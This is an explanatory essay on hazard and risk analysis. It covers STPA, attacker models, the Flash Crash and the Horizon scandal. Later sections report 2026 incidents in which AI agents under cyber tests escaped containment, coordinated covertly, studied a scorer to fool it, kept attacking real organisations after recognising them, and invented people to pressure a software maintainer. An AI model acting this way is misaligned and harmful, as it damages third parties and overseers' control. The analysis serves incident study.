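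William Young and Leveson wrote in 2014 that, in careful comparisons, STPA had found the scenarios that fault trees and failure modes analysis found, plus many more that involved no component failure. It also seemed to take less time. Leveson invented the method, so comparisons by other people would carry more weight. The pounds and kilograms example shows how STPA can find more, because an analyst studying the command to release a drug has to ask where the dose came from even if every machine is working.

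### Starting from the loss

Young and Leveson proposed STPA-Sec, which extends the method to deliberate attacks. They thought security specialists turned to attackers too early. A hospital can't control who wants to attack it and may never learn what an intruder intended, but it does control its own design. It also has only a few kinds of loss to prevent, compared with a very long list of possible threats. An STPA-Sec analysis therefore begins like a safety analysis, with losses, hazards and commands. Analysts consider deliberate causes only at the last stage, when they ask why an unsafe command might occur.

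The error in the child's weight might then come from the scale or from an intruder who edited the record. In either case, the software uses the wrong weight and releases the wrong dose. Young and Leveson gave a similar account of Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges. The control system's estimate of the centrifuges' speed was too low, so it ordered them to speed up when they were already at their maximum.

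One requirement can therefore protect against both accidental and deliberate causes, though seldom equally well. A check on plausible weights would probably stop the record of a 20-kilogram five-year-old from showing 44 kilograms. An intruder who knows about the check can enter 26, which passes and still raises the dose by 30%. To prevent this, the hospital has to control who may edit a weight, and its analysts are unlikely to think of that until they consider deliberate causes. They can reasonably leave adversaries until late in the analysis, but that stage then has to include most of the work of a threat model.

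The method's focus on commands also makes it harder to apply to systems built around flows of data. *Data flow based extension of the system theoretic process analysis* reports limitations in using STPA-Sec on such systems and proposes an extension to address them. For example, the clerk who sells the politician's file does so without ordering a drug or moving a machine, so the hospital's analysts will identify this risk only if they list disclosure as a loss and trace where the records go.

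Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI developers say in their safety frameworks which hazard analysis method they use. A developer that doesn't have a method could assign one or two people to try STPA on a single threat. Someone who already works in system safety could learn it within a few weeks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA to people losing control of AI systems, and describes it as useful for revealing risky scenarios that are not obvious.

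*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies a mismatch between safeguards and models as a hazard, and derives the requirement that safeguards and oversight always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the model in use. Suppose the hospital hands its dose calculations to an AI agent and the supplier later replaces the model with a more capable one. Each safeguard still works as it did when the hospital tested it, but together they may no longer be enough. The requirement is hard to meet because somebody has to measure what the new model can do before it goes into use.

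*RL-STPA* deals with systems that learn by trial and error. In conventional software, the steps of STPA correspond to parts that engineers designed. A trained neural network has learned its own rules for choosing commands, so analysts have to reinterpret the steps. The paper also describes STPA as a worst-case method. This means analysts don't have to guess how likely an attack is, but a hospital with fifty new requirements and money for ten still has to choose among them.

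### When the danger can move

The usual way to weigh a random failure is by its expected loss, the probability of the failure multiplied by the loss it would cause. When there is an attacker, that probability depends on the defence.

Suppose a gang wants to do the hospital as much damage as it can but can attack only one of two systems. In this invented example, a successful attack would cause a loss of 100 if it hit the records database and 60 if it hit the ordering service, and an attack on either succeeds half the time. The gang attacks the database, for an expected loss of 50. The hospital then halves the chance of success there to 25%, which lowers the expected loss from a database attack to 25. The gang now does more damage by attacking the ordering service, where the expected loss is 0.5 × 60 = 30. The hospital's expected loss therefore falls by 20, rather than the 25 it would have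 fallen by if the gang had kept attacking the database.

| | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker who picks the better target | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Random failure of both, at fixed rates | 80 | 55 | 25 |

In the second row, each system independently fails half the time, so the total loss is the sum of their losses. Protecting the database better does not make the ordering service fail more often, so the full saving of 25 remains.

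If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of success at the two targets, the attacker will choose the target with the higher expected loss, so the hospital's expected loss is the larger of 100*p*₁ and 60*p*₂. Once *p*₁ has fallen to 30%, lowering it further doesn't reduce that loss unless *p*₂ falls too. The hospital in the example lowered *p*₁ past that point. If it could have moved an eighth of the 25 percentage points of protection from the database to the ordering service at the same price, the two targets would have been equally attractive and the expected loss would have fallen to about 28. Against random failure, the hospital would have done best to keep all 25 points at the database.

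After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies often ranked targets by multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds) and consequence. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that a defender cannot work out from such scores how best to spend a budget. The numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and the scores for separate targets do not add up to a total risk. In the example, the two targets would score 50 and 30 if the analyst assumed an attack on each, but the gang can attack only one.

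Cox also objected that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose nobody watches the hospital's network on half of all nights, and attacks succeed 80% of the time on those nights and 20% of the time on the others. The average vulnerability is 50%, so if the gang attacks on one night in ten, the formula predicts a successful attack on 5% of nights. If the gang attacks just as often but only when nobody is watching, it will succeed on 8% of nights.

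His alternative was a two-level calculation in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence for which that response does the least damage. The two-target example is a very small case of this.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was more moderate. It found it sensible to divide risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and it considered the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, which multiply the three, close to the state of the art. But it judged multiplication inadequate for terrorism, because a choice that changes one of the terms also affects the others.

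*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) showed that even accurate records can mislead a defender. In the paper's invented data, a defender has counted past attacks of two types.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
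| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type B is easier for both groups, and looks harder in the first row only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against type A. If the new defences push attackers towards type B, the success rate within each group roughly doubles.

In another of their examples, an attacker can find out before striking whether the more promising of two plans will work. The defender expects to save 540,000 lives by guarding heavily against that plan alone, and 576,000 by guarding less heavily against both. Guarding against both saves more because an attacker who learns that the first plan would fail turns to the second. Supporters of the formula objected that toy examples like these do not prove that the alternatives would work at full scale. That is fair. One counterexample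 is enough to refute a general rule, but it does not show how often the rule misleads in practice.

### Attackers who try harder

An attacker can also respond to a better defence by putting more effort into the same target. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, modelled a defender who divides spending between the two dangers and an attacker who chooses how much effort to make. In their main example, the chance that an attack does damage is

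*P* = *a* / (10 × (*a* + *d* + *c*)),

where *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is spending on defence and *c* is the security the target already has. The attacker gains *u* from a success and pays one unit for each unit of effort, so he chooses *a* to make *uP* − *a* as large as possible. The solution is

*a* = √(*u*(*d* + *c*)/10) − (*d* + *c*),

or zero if that is negative. With *u* = 500 and *c* = 1, values that Zhuang and Bier use in their graphs, the formulas give these results.

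| Spending on defence | Attacker's effort | Chance of damage | Chance of damage had effort stayed at 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 10.8 | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| 11.5 | 12.5 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 8.4 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| 49 | 0 | 0% | 1.1% |

At first the attacker works harder to make up for the better defence, so the defender gets less protection for her money than a calculation that assumes fixed attacker effort would predict. At higher spending the attack stops being worth the effort, and at 49 the attacker gives up altogether and the defence does better than the fixed-effort calculation predicts. Zhuang and Bier conclude that a defender usually gains by letting attackers see her defences in advance, because defences cannot deter an attacker who does not know about them.

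Unlike a storm, an attacker chooses where to strike, so adding targets can change how a defender should divide her money between protection against attack and protection against natural disaster. In one example from Zhuang and Bier, a defender with a single target should give it one unit of protection against attack and none against disaster. When they add a second target that appeals much more to the attacker, he moves all his effort there, and the defender should then protect the first target only against disaster. Zhuang and Bier suggest on this basis that the US Department of Homeland Security may have overemphasized terrorism relative to natural disasters.

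The model alone doesn't fully support that advice. Zhuang and Bier offer the model for qualitative insight, because its parameters are hard to estimate, and they assume that each side knows the other's options and values. They also exclude intelligence work and border security from the conclusion, since these protect many targets at once. *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) later added protection that works against both dangers. For the hospital, that might be a paper copy of each patient's current drug orders, which would be equally useful after a flood or an attack.

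### A search without malice

An AI agent does not fit easily on either side of this division. Brown and Cox limited their warning to adversaries and wrote that no similar limitation applies to natural hazards or engineered systems. But they based the warning on the fact that terrorists research their options and follow a decision rule, which does not depend on malice. An AI agent is an engineered system that can also research its options and follow a decision rule. If engineers close a gap that it has used for reward hacking, it may well find another.

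The attacker's calculation is therefore the better starting point for an agent that searches, but it needs to change because the agent pursues a score that may have little to do with the harm, whereas the gang wants the outcome the hospital fears. Suppose the hospital uses an agent to clear a queue of drug orders that need checking, and the agent has found two shortcuts. The numbers are again invented.

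| Shortcut | Gain in the agent's score | Harm to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Approve vitamin orders without checking them | 10 | 5 |
| Switch off allergy warnings | 8 | 60 |

The agent takes the first shortcut, and the harm is 5. When an engineer notices and blocks that shortcut, the agent takes the second, and the harm rises to 60. In the two-target example, blocking the gang's best option could only reduce the loss, because the gang was already doing the most damage it could. But when an agent is indifferent to the harm, closing a fairly harmless gap first can make matters worse. Zhuang and Bier's model can represent this case because it allows the attacker and the defender to value the same target differently.

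A fixed rate is still useful for the agent because, unlike the gang, it doesn't study the hospital's plans between runs. If the hospital tests the same model with the same tools on 1,000 orders and the agent switches off the warnings in 30, 3% is a reasonable estimate for similar orders on the ward, provided the agent doesn't behave differently when it can recognise a test. Once the supplier updates the model or an engineer blocks a shortcut, the estimate no longer holds and the hospital has to repeat the test.

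## Three events explained both ways

Investigators of a real failure, unlike the writer who invented the hospital example, have to work back from the damage to its causes. They often rely on records kept by a person or system under suspicion, and they may stop at the first fault or culprit they find. US market regulators blamed interacting programs for the stock-market crash of 2010, then charged a trader five years later. The British Post Office blamed its branch managers first, and prosecuted them for years before a court found that its software could have caused the missing sums. A similar dispute has begun over the AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, and even the word "rogue" is contentious.

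### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because investors were worried about Greek government debt. Soon after 2:40 pm in New York, they plunged. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%. It regained most of the sudden loss within about 20 minutes. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

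*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September by the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, traced the crash to trading in the E-mini. This is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of similar size had taken more than five hours.

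A rule of this kind can make a program sell faster in response to trading that its own sales set off. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the fund's contracts at first. Those programs avoid holding large positions, so they soon began to sell, often to one another. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, so that the fund's program sells about 900 in the next. If high-frequency trading doubles the volume to 20,000, the fund's program sells about 1,800, even though nobody new wants to buy.

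In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, and ended with only about 200 more than they started with. The price of the E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

On this account, the crash was interaction harm in a tightly coupled system of the kind Perrow described. CME Group, which owns the exchange, objected that the fund was legitimately protecting itself and that its orders made up less than 9% of trading while it was selling. That percentage understates the fund's effect, because its program only sold, while much of the other trading consisted of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. In a 2017 study of the trading records, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found that the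 high-frequency traders had not changed their usual pattern when prices fell. This time, however, the pace of a very large seller depended on their trading volume.

In April 2015, British police arrested the culprit, Navinder Sarao, at the request of US prosecutors. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. He was a spoofer, meaning he placed orders he intended to cancel, to make other traders believe that many people wanted to sell. His program placed several large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so everyone could see them but hardly anyone would accept them. Other traders and their programs lowered their prices in response, and Sarao profited from the movement.

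US authorities alleged that on the day of the crash Sarao's false orders were worth up to about $200 million and at times made up 20% to 29% of all visible offers to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in prison and a year of home confinement.

The plea establishes that he deceived the market, but not how far his orders moved it that afternoon. When the CFTC announced its case, its head of enforcement called him significantly responsible for an order imbalance that was one of the conditions for the crash, which is a much weaker claim than saying that he caused it. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin doubted even that smaller role. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016), they examined every order in the E-mini market to the millisecond, including those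 that never led to a trade. They concluded that Sarao's spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that he could hardly have foreseen one. They found that the data fitted the regulators' first explanation, a very large sale in a nervous market, and they built a simulation in which such a sale produces a crash without any spoofer.

The timing also suggests that Sarao was not the main cause. He switched his program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and he used similar methods on many other days without a crash. He may still have contributed, since two hours of false selling pressure could have left fewer buyers for the fund. But his intent cannot explain why the price fell so fast or why a five-second pause was enough to stop the fall. He wanted small movements he could profit from. In the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, he deceived people purposely but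 was at most reckless about a crash.

Sarao's fraud also depended on the programs that the regulators had studied. False orders are profitable only if others react to them at once, so Sarao made his money from the same quick reactions that made the crash so fast.

### Horizon and the missing money

The Post Office has thousands of local branches in the United Kingdom, most of them run by self-employed managers called subpostmasters. In 1999 it began installing an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Fujitsu. At the end of each accounting period, a manager counted the cash in the branch and compared it with Horizon's total. If the cash fell short, the Post Office told the manager to make up the difference.

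Many managers paid from their savings. Some signed accounts they knew to be wrong, because otherwise they could not open the next day. The Post Office can bring its own criminal prosecutions, and over fifteen years it prosecuted about 700 people for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in all, including those charged by other prosecutors.

The Post Office explained the shortfalls as intended misuse. It reasoned that the manager had access to the cash and might have wanted it, and it treated Horizon's total as evidence that some was missing. Prosecutors often had no other evidence of theft. Managers who called the helpline later recalled being told that nobody else was having such trouble, which made it harder for them to suspect the software.

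Even a rare fault can produce this pattern. In an invented example, if each of 12,000 branches had a one in 1,000 chance per year of a large false shortfall, there would be about 12 a year and 180 in fifteen years. If large thefts were equally rare, any given shortfall would be as likely to come from a fault as from a theft, and an investigator could not tell which from Horizon's total. An investigator who visits only one branch may still dismiss a fault as too unlikely.

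Horizon's faults could be very simple. In 2015 a manager at an office in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon counted the money four times. The branch then appeared to be £24,000 short, though nobody had taken any money.

Alan Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts. Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version was not remotely robust and that its 2010 replacement was better but still faulty. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts from outside the branch without the manager knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In May 2024 the UK Parliament quashed most of the rest with a single Act, and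 the Scottish Parliament passed its own Act.

The Act cleared people without a review of each case, and ministers accepted that some of them might really have stolen. The rulings on the software establish that Horizon's figures could not prove theft, but not that no theft took place. This distinction hardly matters for most of those convicted, because the figures were the evidence against them.

Software faults explain the false shortfalls much better than they explain the convictions. Investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses were involved between a wrong total and a prison sentence, and some of them had reason to doubt the total. Notes from a 2010 meeting of Post Office and Fujitsu staff describe a fault that had affected about 60 branches. Those present worried that news of the fault could damage confidence in Horizon and affect court cases in which managers disputed its data. According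 to documents at the public inquiry, an account of the fault reached the Post Office's criminal lawyers days before the trial of Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. The lawyers did not disclose it. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and she was pregnant when she went to prison.

In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its usual expert witness, the Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins, had not told courts about faults he knew of. Jenkins later told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, published the first volume of his findings in July 2025. He was satisfied that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or at least should have known that the original system could make errors. The Post Office had nevertheless maintained that its data was always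 accurate. He also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them.

This makes intent relevant again, though the Post Office had looked for it in the wrong people. There is little sign that anyone there set out to jail innocent people. Staff who had heard of the faults and continued to rely on the figures were more like the benefits director with her forecast, or the project manager with his test report. How strong the resemblance is depends on the date and the person, since an investigator in 2001 had much less evidence of the faults than a lawyer who had read Clarke's advice.

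The law of evidence made the mistake harder to correct. A 1984 Act required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal court in England and Wales to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this impractical, and Parliament repealed the requirement with effect from 2000, as Horizon was reaching the branches. Courts then returned to presuming that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

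The presumption that a machine was working correctly is sensible for a speedometer, which a defendant can have tested. A branch manager could not test Horizon because Fujitsu and the Post Office, her accuser, held the fault records, yet she had to produce evidence of a fault. A court that presumes Horizon's total is right also goes some way towards presuming that the person who handled the cash did something wrong.

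In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change the presumption, and acknowledged the presumption's role in the Horizon cases. The call closed that April. It did not change the presumption, because only new legislation or a ruling by a higher court can do that.

### The agents under test

Unlike Horizon, which never chose a step on its own, the agents in the incidents of July 2026 chose many. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers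 and copied four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

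The attack began with tasks that had no proper solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken through the flaw the agent has to use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

The agents soon worked out how to produce correct flags without using the flaws. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They then spent much of their effort learning about the scorer so that they could fool it, and searched Hugging Face for clues. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed days earlier with the flags they had, and the attack gained them nothing.

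No attacker directed any of this, and nobody at OpenAI asked for it. Each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw. Explaining the event by intent therefore means looking at choices OpenAI made without wanting this result. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability, and had let some agents run for days.

Its staff had received warnings too. In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff linked it to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that the run need not stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July, the day before the agents set up a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before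 Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as a failure to notice and act on several signs. OpenAI said the leaders who handled the July alarm had not understood the significance of the messages.

An explanation by system behaviour starts with training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complicated forms of cheating became more frequent during the run, and that training then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. This is reward hacking followed by broader misbehaviour, as in the experiments where models that learned to cheat on programming tasks started to misbehave elsewhere.

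The scoring may have encouraged the cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports that Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors pointed out that an agent that admitted failure got the same result as one caught cheating. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point and any failure is worth 0. An agent with a 10% chance of cheating successfully can expect 0.1 points from trying and 0 from admitting failure. If getting caught lost the agent a point, it could expect 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 from trying, so admitting failure would score higher. Knox thinks this was probably one cause of the behaviour. However, a test score does not itself train a model, so the argument depends on habits the model had already learned.

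METR's evidence from August 2026 shows that the agents often described the attack in their written reasoning as outside the scope of their task, and sometimes as unethical. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This contradicts early reports such as Fortune (2026), which wrote in late July that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task.

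A few agents held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. But over 90% of the agents active on the message board as the attack grew took part. In its search, METR found no agents that alerted a human and at most six that had considered it.

METR had to rely heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. The model had taken part in the attack and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had been misled by the model. METR and OpenAI had also agreed on a scope that left out how the behaviour arose in training and how well the safeguards worked. The evidence that agents recognised the limits of their task is strong because it appears in many transcripts, but the account of why they crossed those limits is less certain because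 it depends on what they wrote about their own motives.

OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI made the measurement itself and has an interest in reassuring its customers. If the result is roughly right, the tendency came from training, but the decision to test without the usual controls made such attacks much more likely.

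OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the break-in mainly as a security issue, but during the inquiry came to see it as the work of models that had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Engineers with either view will repair the security holes the agents used, but those who blame misalignment will also expect the agents to look for others.

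### Two more laboratories

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests.

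The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

- Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's system, and carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Early on, its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then talked itself back into believing in the simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
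- An unreleased research model attacked one company's application, worked out that the company had nothing to do with the test, and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That explanation fits the research model well, since a false statement in the prompt misled it and it stopped when it found out. It fits Opus 4.7 poorly, because the false statement explains why that model started its attack but not why it continued after recognising the truth. Anthropic itself judged that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. By September the company had disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on an outside system, according to the Hindustan Times.

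The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a case of its own on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber security challenge with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

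AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought such an instruction necessary. Some prompts also contained errors that led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. These errors cannot be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

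AISI's rate of ten runs in 122, or about 8%, is not directly comparable with Anthropic's six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI included unsuccessful attempts and gave a single hard challenge to agents with open internet access, while Anthropic counted only actual break-ins across many different tests. Neither figure estimates how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

### The argument over "rogue"

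The press soon called the agents "rogue". Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* used the word for the AISI case, and many other articles used it for Hugging Face. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who drew up the decision tree of risks with Critch, prefers the term "loss of control". At a conference in November, he said that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure to the agents, and that similar events could easily happen in financial markets.

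The journalist Eoin Higgins argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026) that calling agents "rogue" protects companies by shifting responsibility to their software. The word implies that an agent independently decided to do something prohibited, and he sees no sign of that in the incidents he discusses. He was writing mainly about OpenAI agents that had resorted to hacking while collecting information from government websites, which in his view OpenAI could have forbidden but did not. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) also rejects the word, as an anthropomorphism that obscures important issues, but takes the danger seriously and reports researchers' calls for a slowdown. It says agents evaded containment in the AISI case, which AISI denies.

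The facts of the three incidents can be sorted by how people were involved in them.

| | What people decided | What people got wrong | What nobody asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To set the goal of capturing flags, switch off filters, let agents run for days and resume testing on 7 July | They set impossible tasks without meaning to, and missed the significance of earlier warnings | Messages between separate agents and the attack on Hugging Face |
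| Anthropic | To set the goal of capturing flags and test without the usual filters | They left internet access open and told the models there was none | Break-ins at three organisations, and the choice to continue when a target was plainly real |
| AISI | To allow internet access and switch off filters | They wrote some prompts incorrectly and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live | Invented identities and pressure on a real maintainer |

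Higgins's argument is strongest on the facts in the first two columns. Every incident needed a goal, tools and weakened safeguards, and people supplied all of them. His claim about AISI's case would also be sound, since nobody had told those agents not to deceive strangers, but it doesn't hold for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's instructions restricted the agents to one flaw in one program, and the agents repeatedly acknowledged in their reasoning that they were going further.

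Russell's phrase describes the last column better, and it need not excuse anyone, since a driver can lose control of a car because he was speeding. Russell himself said the attack happened because OpenAI had asked its agents to do well in an exam. "Rogue" is less useful because it suggests that the agents had turned against their developers, when they were still pursuing the score their developers had given them as a goal.

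In a lawsuit of 16 November, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly reported only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that no court has tested the allegations and that the larger number is not a count of successful attacks.

Two days later OpenAI disclosed another case. An agent had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to someone with no right to see it, though it never ran them. The company suspects, but is not sure, that this behaviour was an unintended result of training models to resist prompt injection, a form of deliberate misuse in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read.

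## Which danger is larger

A few well-investigated events can show that both kinds of harm happen, but not which danger is larger. Investigators and reporters chose them because they were unusual. "Larger" is also ambiguous, since one kind of harm may happen more often while the other could do more damage per event. Suppose software errors cost a country £1 million each and happen a hundred times a year, while an act of sabotage would cost £10 billion but has a 1% chance of happening in any year. Each has an expected cost of £100 million a year. But a ten-year record would contain about a thousand errors and probably no sabotage, so someone counting incidents would learn a lot about the errors and almost nothing about the sabotage.

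### Outages and break-ins

Telephone and internet companies in the European Union must tell their national regulator about security incidents that significantly disrupt their services. The regulators send yearly summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) sorts the 188 incidents from 2024 by root cause. It measures the damage in user hours, so 10,000 customers without service for three hours count as 30,000 user hours.

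| Root cause | Incidents | Share of incidents | User hours lost (millions) | Per incident (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 | 60% | 548 | 4.8 |
| Human error | 35 | 19% | 402 | 11.5 |
| Natural event | 25 | 13% | 605 | 24.2 |
| Malicious action | 15 | 8% | 184 | 12.3 |

Malicious action was the rarest cause of incidents, but users lost about two and a half times as many hours in the average malicious incident as in the average system failure. Arson, cut cables and stolen cables, not hacking, appear to account for nearly all the hours lost to malicious action. Over the whole period since 2012, malicious actions caused 6% of 1,930 incidents. About half of the malicious incidents were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it stops working.

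The damage from each cause varies too much from year to year to support a firm ranking. In 2023, system failures accounted for 88% of the user hours lost and natural events for 2%. In 2024, natural events accounted for the largest share, 35%, mostly because of floods and storms. The hours lost to faulty software updates fell from 2,731 million in 2023 to 524 million in 2024.

Those updates are also hard to classify. An engineer who releases a bad update has made a mistake, but the update is also faulty software, so whoever fills in the form has to choose between human error and system failure. Naydenov and colleagues list 341 million of the 524 million hours under human error and 183 million under system failure.

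Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) shows almost the reverse. Verizon, an American telecoms company, collects cases from nearly a hundred contributors, including firms that investigate break-ins, police forces and cyber insurers. The report covers more than 22,000 breaches, mostly from late 2024 to late 2025. A breach means a confirmed disclosure of data to someone with no right to it, so an ordinary outage does not count.

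| Pattern | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| System intrusion | 36% | 61% |
| Social engineering (tricking people) | 22% | 17% |
| Basic attacks on web applications | 9% | 10% |
| Miscellaneous errors | 25% | 8% |
| Privilege misuse | 8% | 3% |

About nine in ten breaches in the newest edition therefore involve an attacker or someone abusing their access. "Privilege misuse" is only a small part of misuse in the wider sense because it excludes outsiders who broke in. The share of breaches due to error has fallen by two-thirds in two editions. Organisations may have become more careful, but the share would also fall if attacks had increased or if more of the contributors were firms that respond to attacks.

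Verizon's labels also obscure how much unintended behaviour was involved in deliberate breaches. In 62% of all breaches, somebody contributed without meaning to, for instance by believing a false message. Attackers most often got in by exploiting software flaws, and organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the most critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. An investigator could reasonably call a breach through an unfixed flaw either an intrusion or a failure of maintenance, depending on whether they start from the attacker or the software.

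Insiders are involved in 12% of breaches, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR*, and many of those cases are mistakes or shortcuts that went wrong. The insider share ranges from 5% in manufacturing to 22% in education. The share is also high in hospitals, at 19%, but Verizon warns that reporting requirements differ by industry, so a high figure may partly reflect stricter rules.

### When malice overtook malfunction

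Since 2020 the EU has also collected incident reports from sectors such as health, banking and energy. In ENISA's figures for all sectors as of June 2026, malicious actions overtook system failures in 2025.

| Year | Malicious incidents | System failures | User hours lost to malice (millions) | User hours lost to system failure (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 256 | 645 | 12,966 | 11,419 |
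| 2023 | 457 | 625 | 3,397 | 3,492 |
| 2024 | 466 | 753 | 805 | 619 |
| 2025 | 941 | 447 | 22 | 187 |
| 2026, first quarter | 608 | 259 | 0.7 | 806 |

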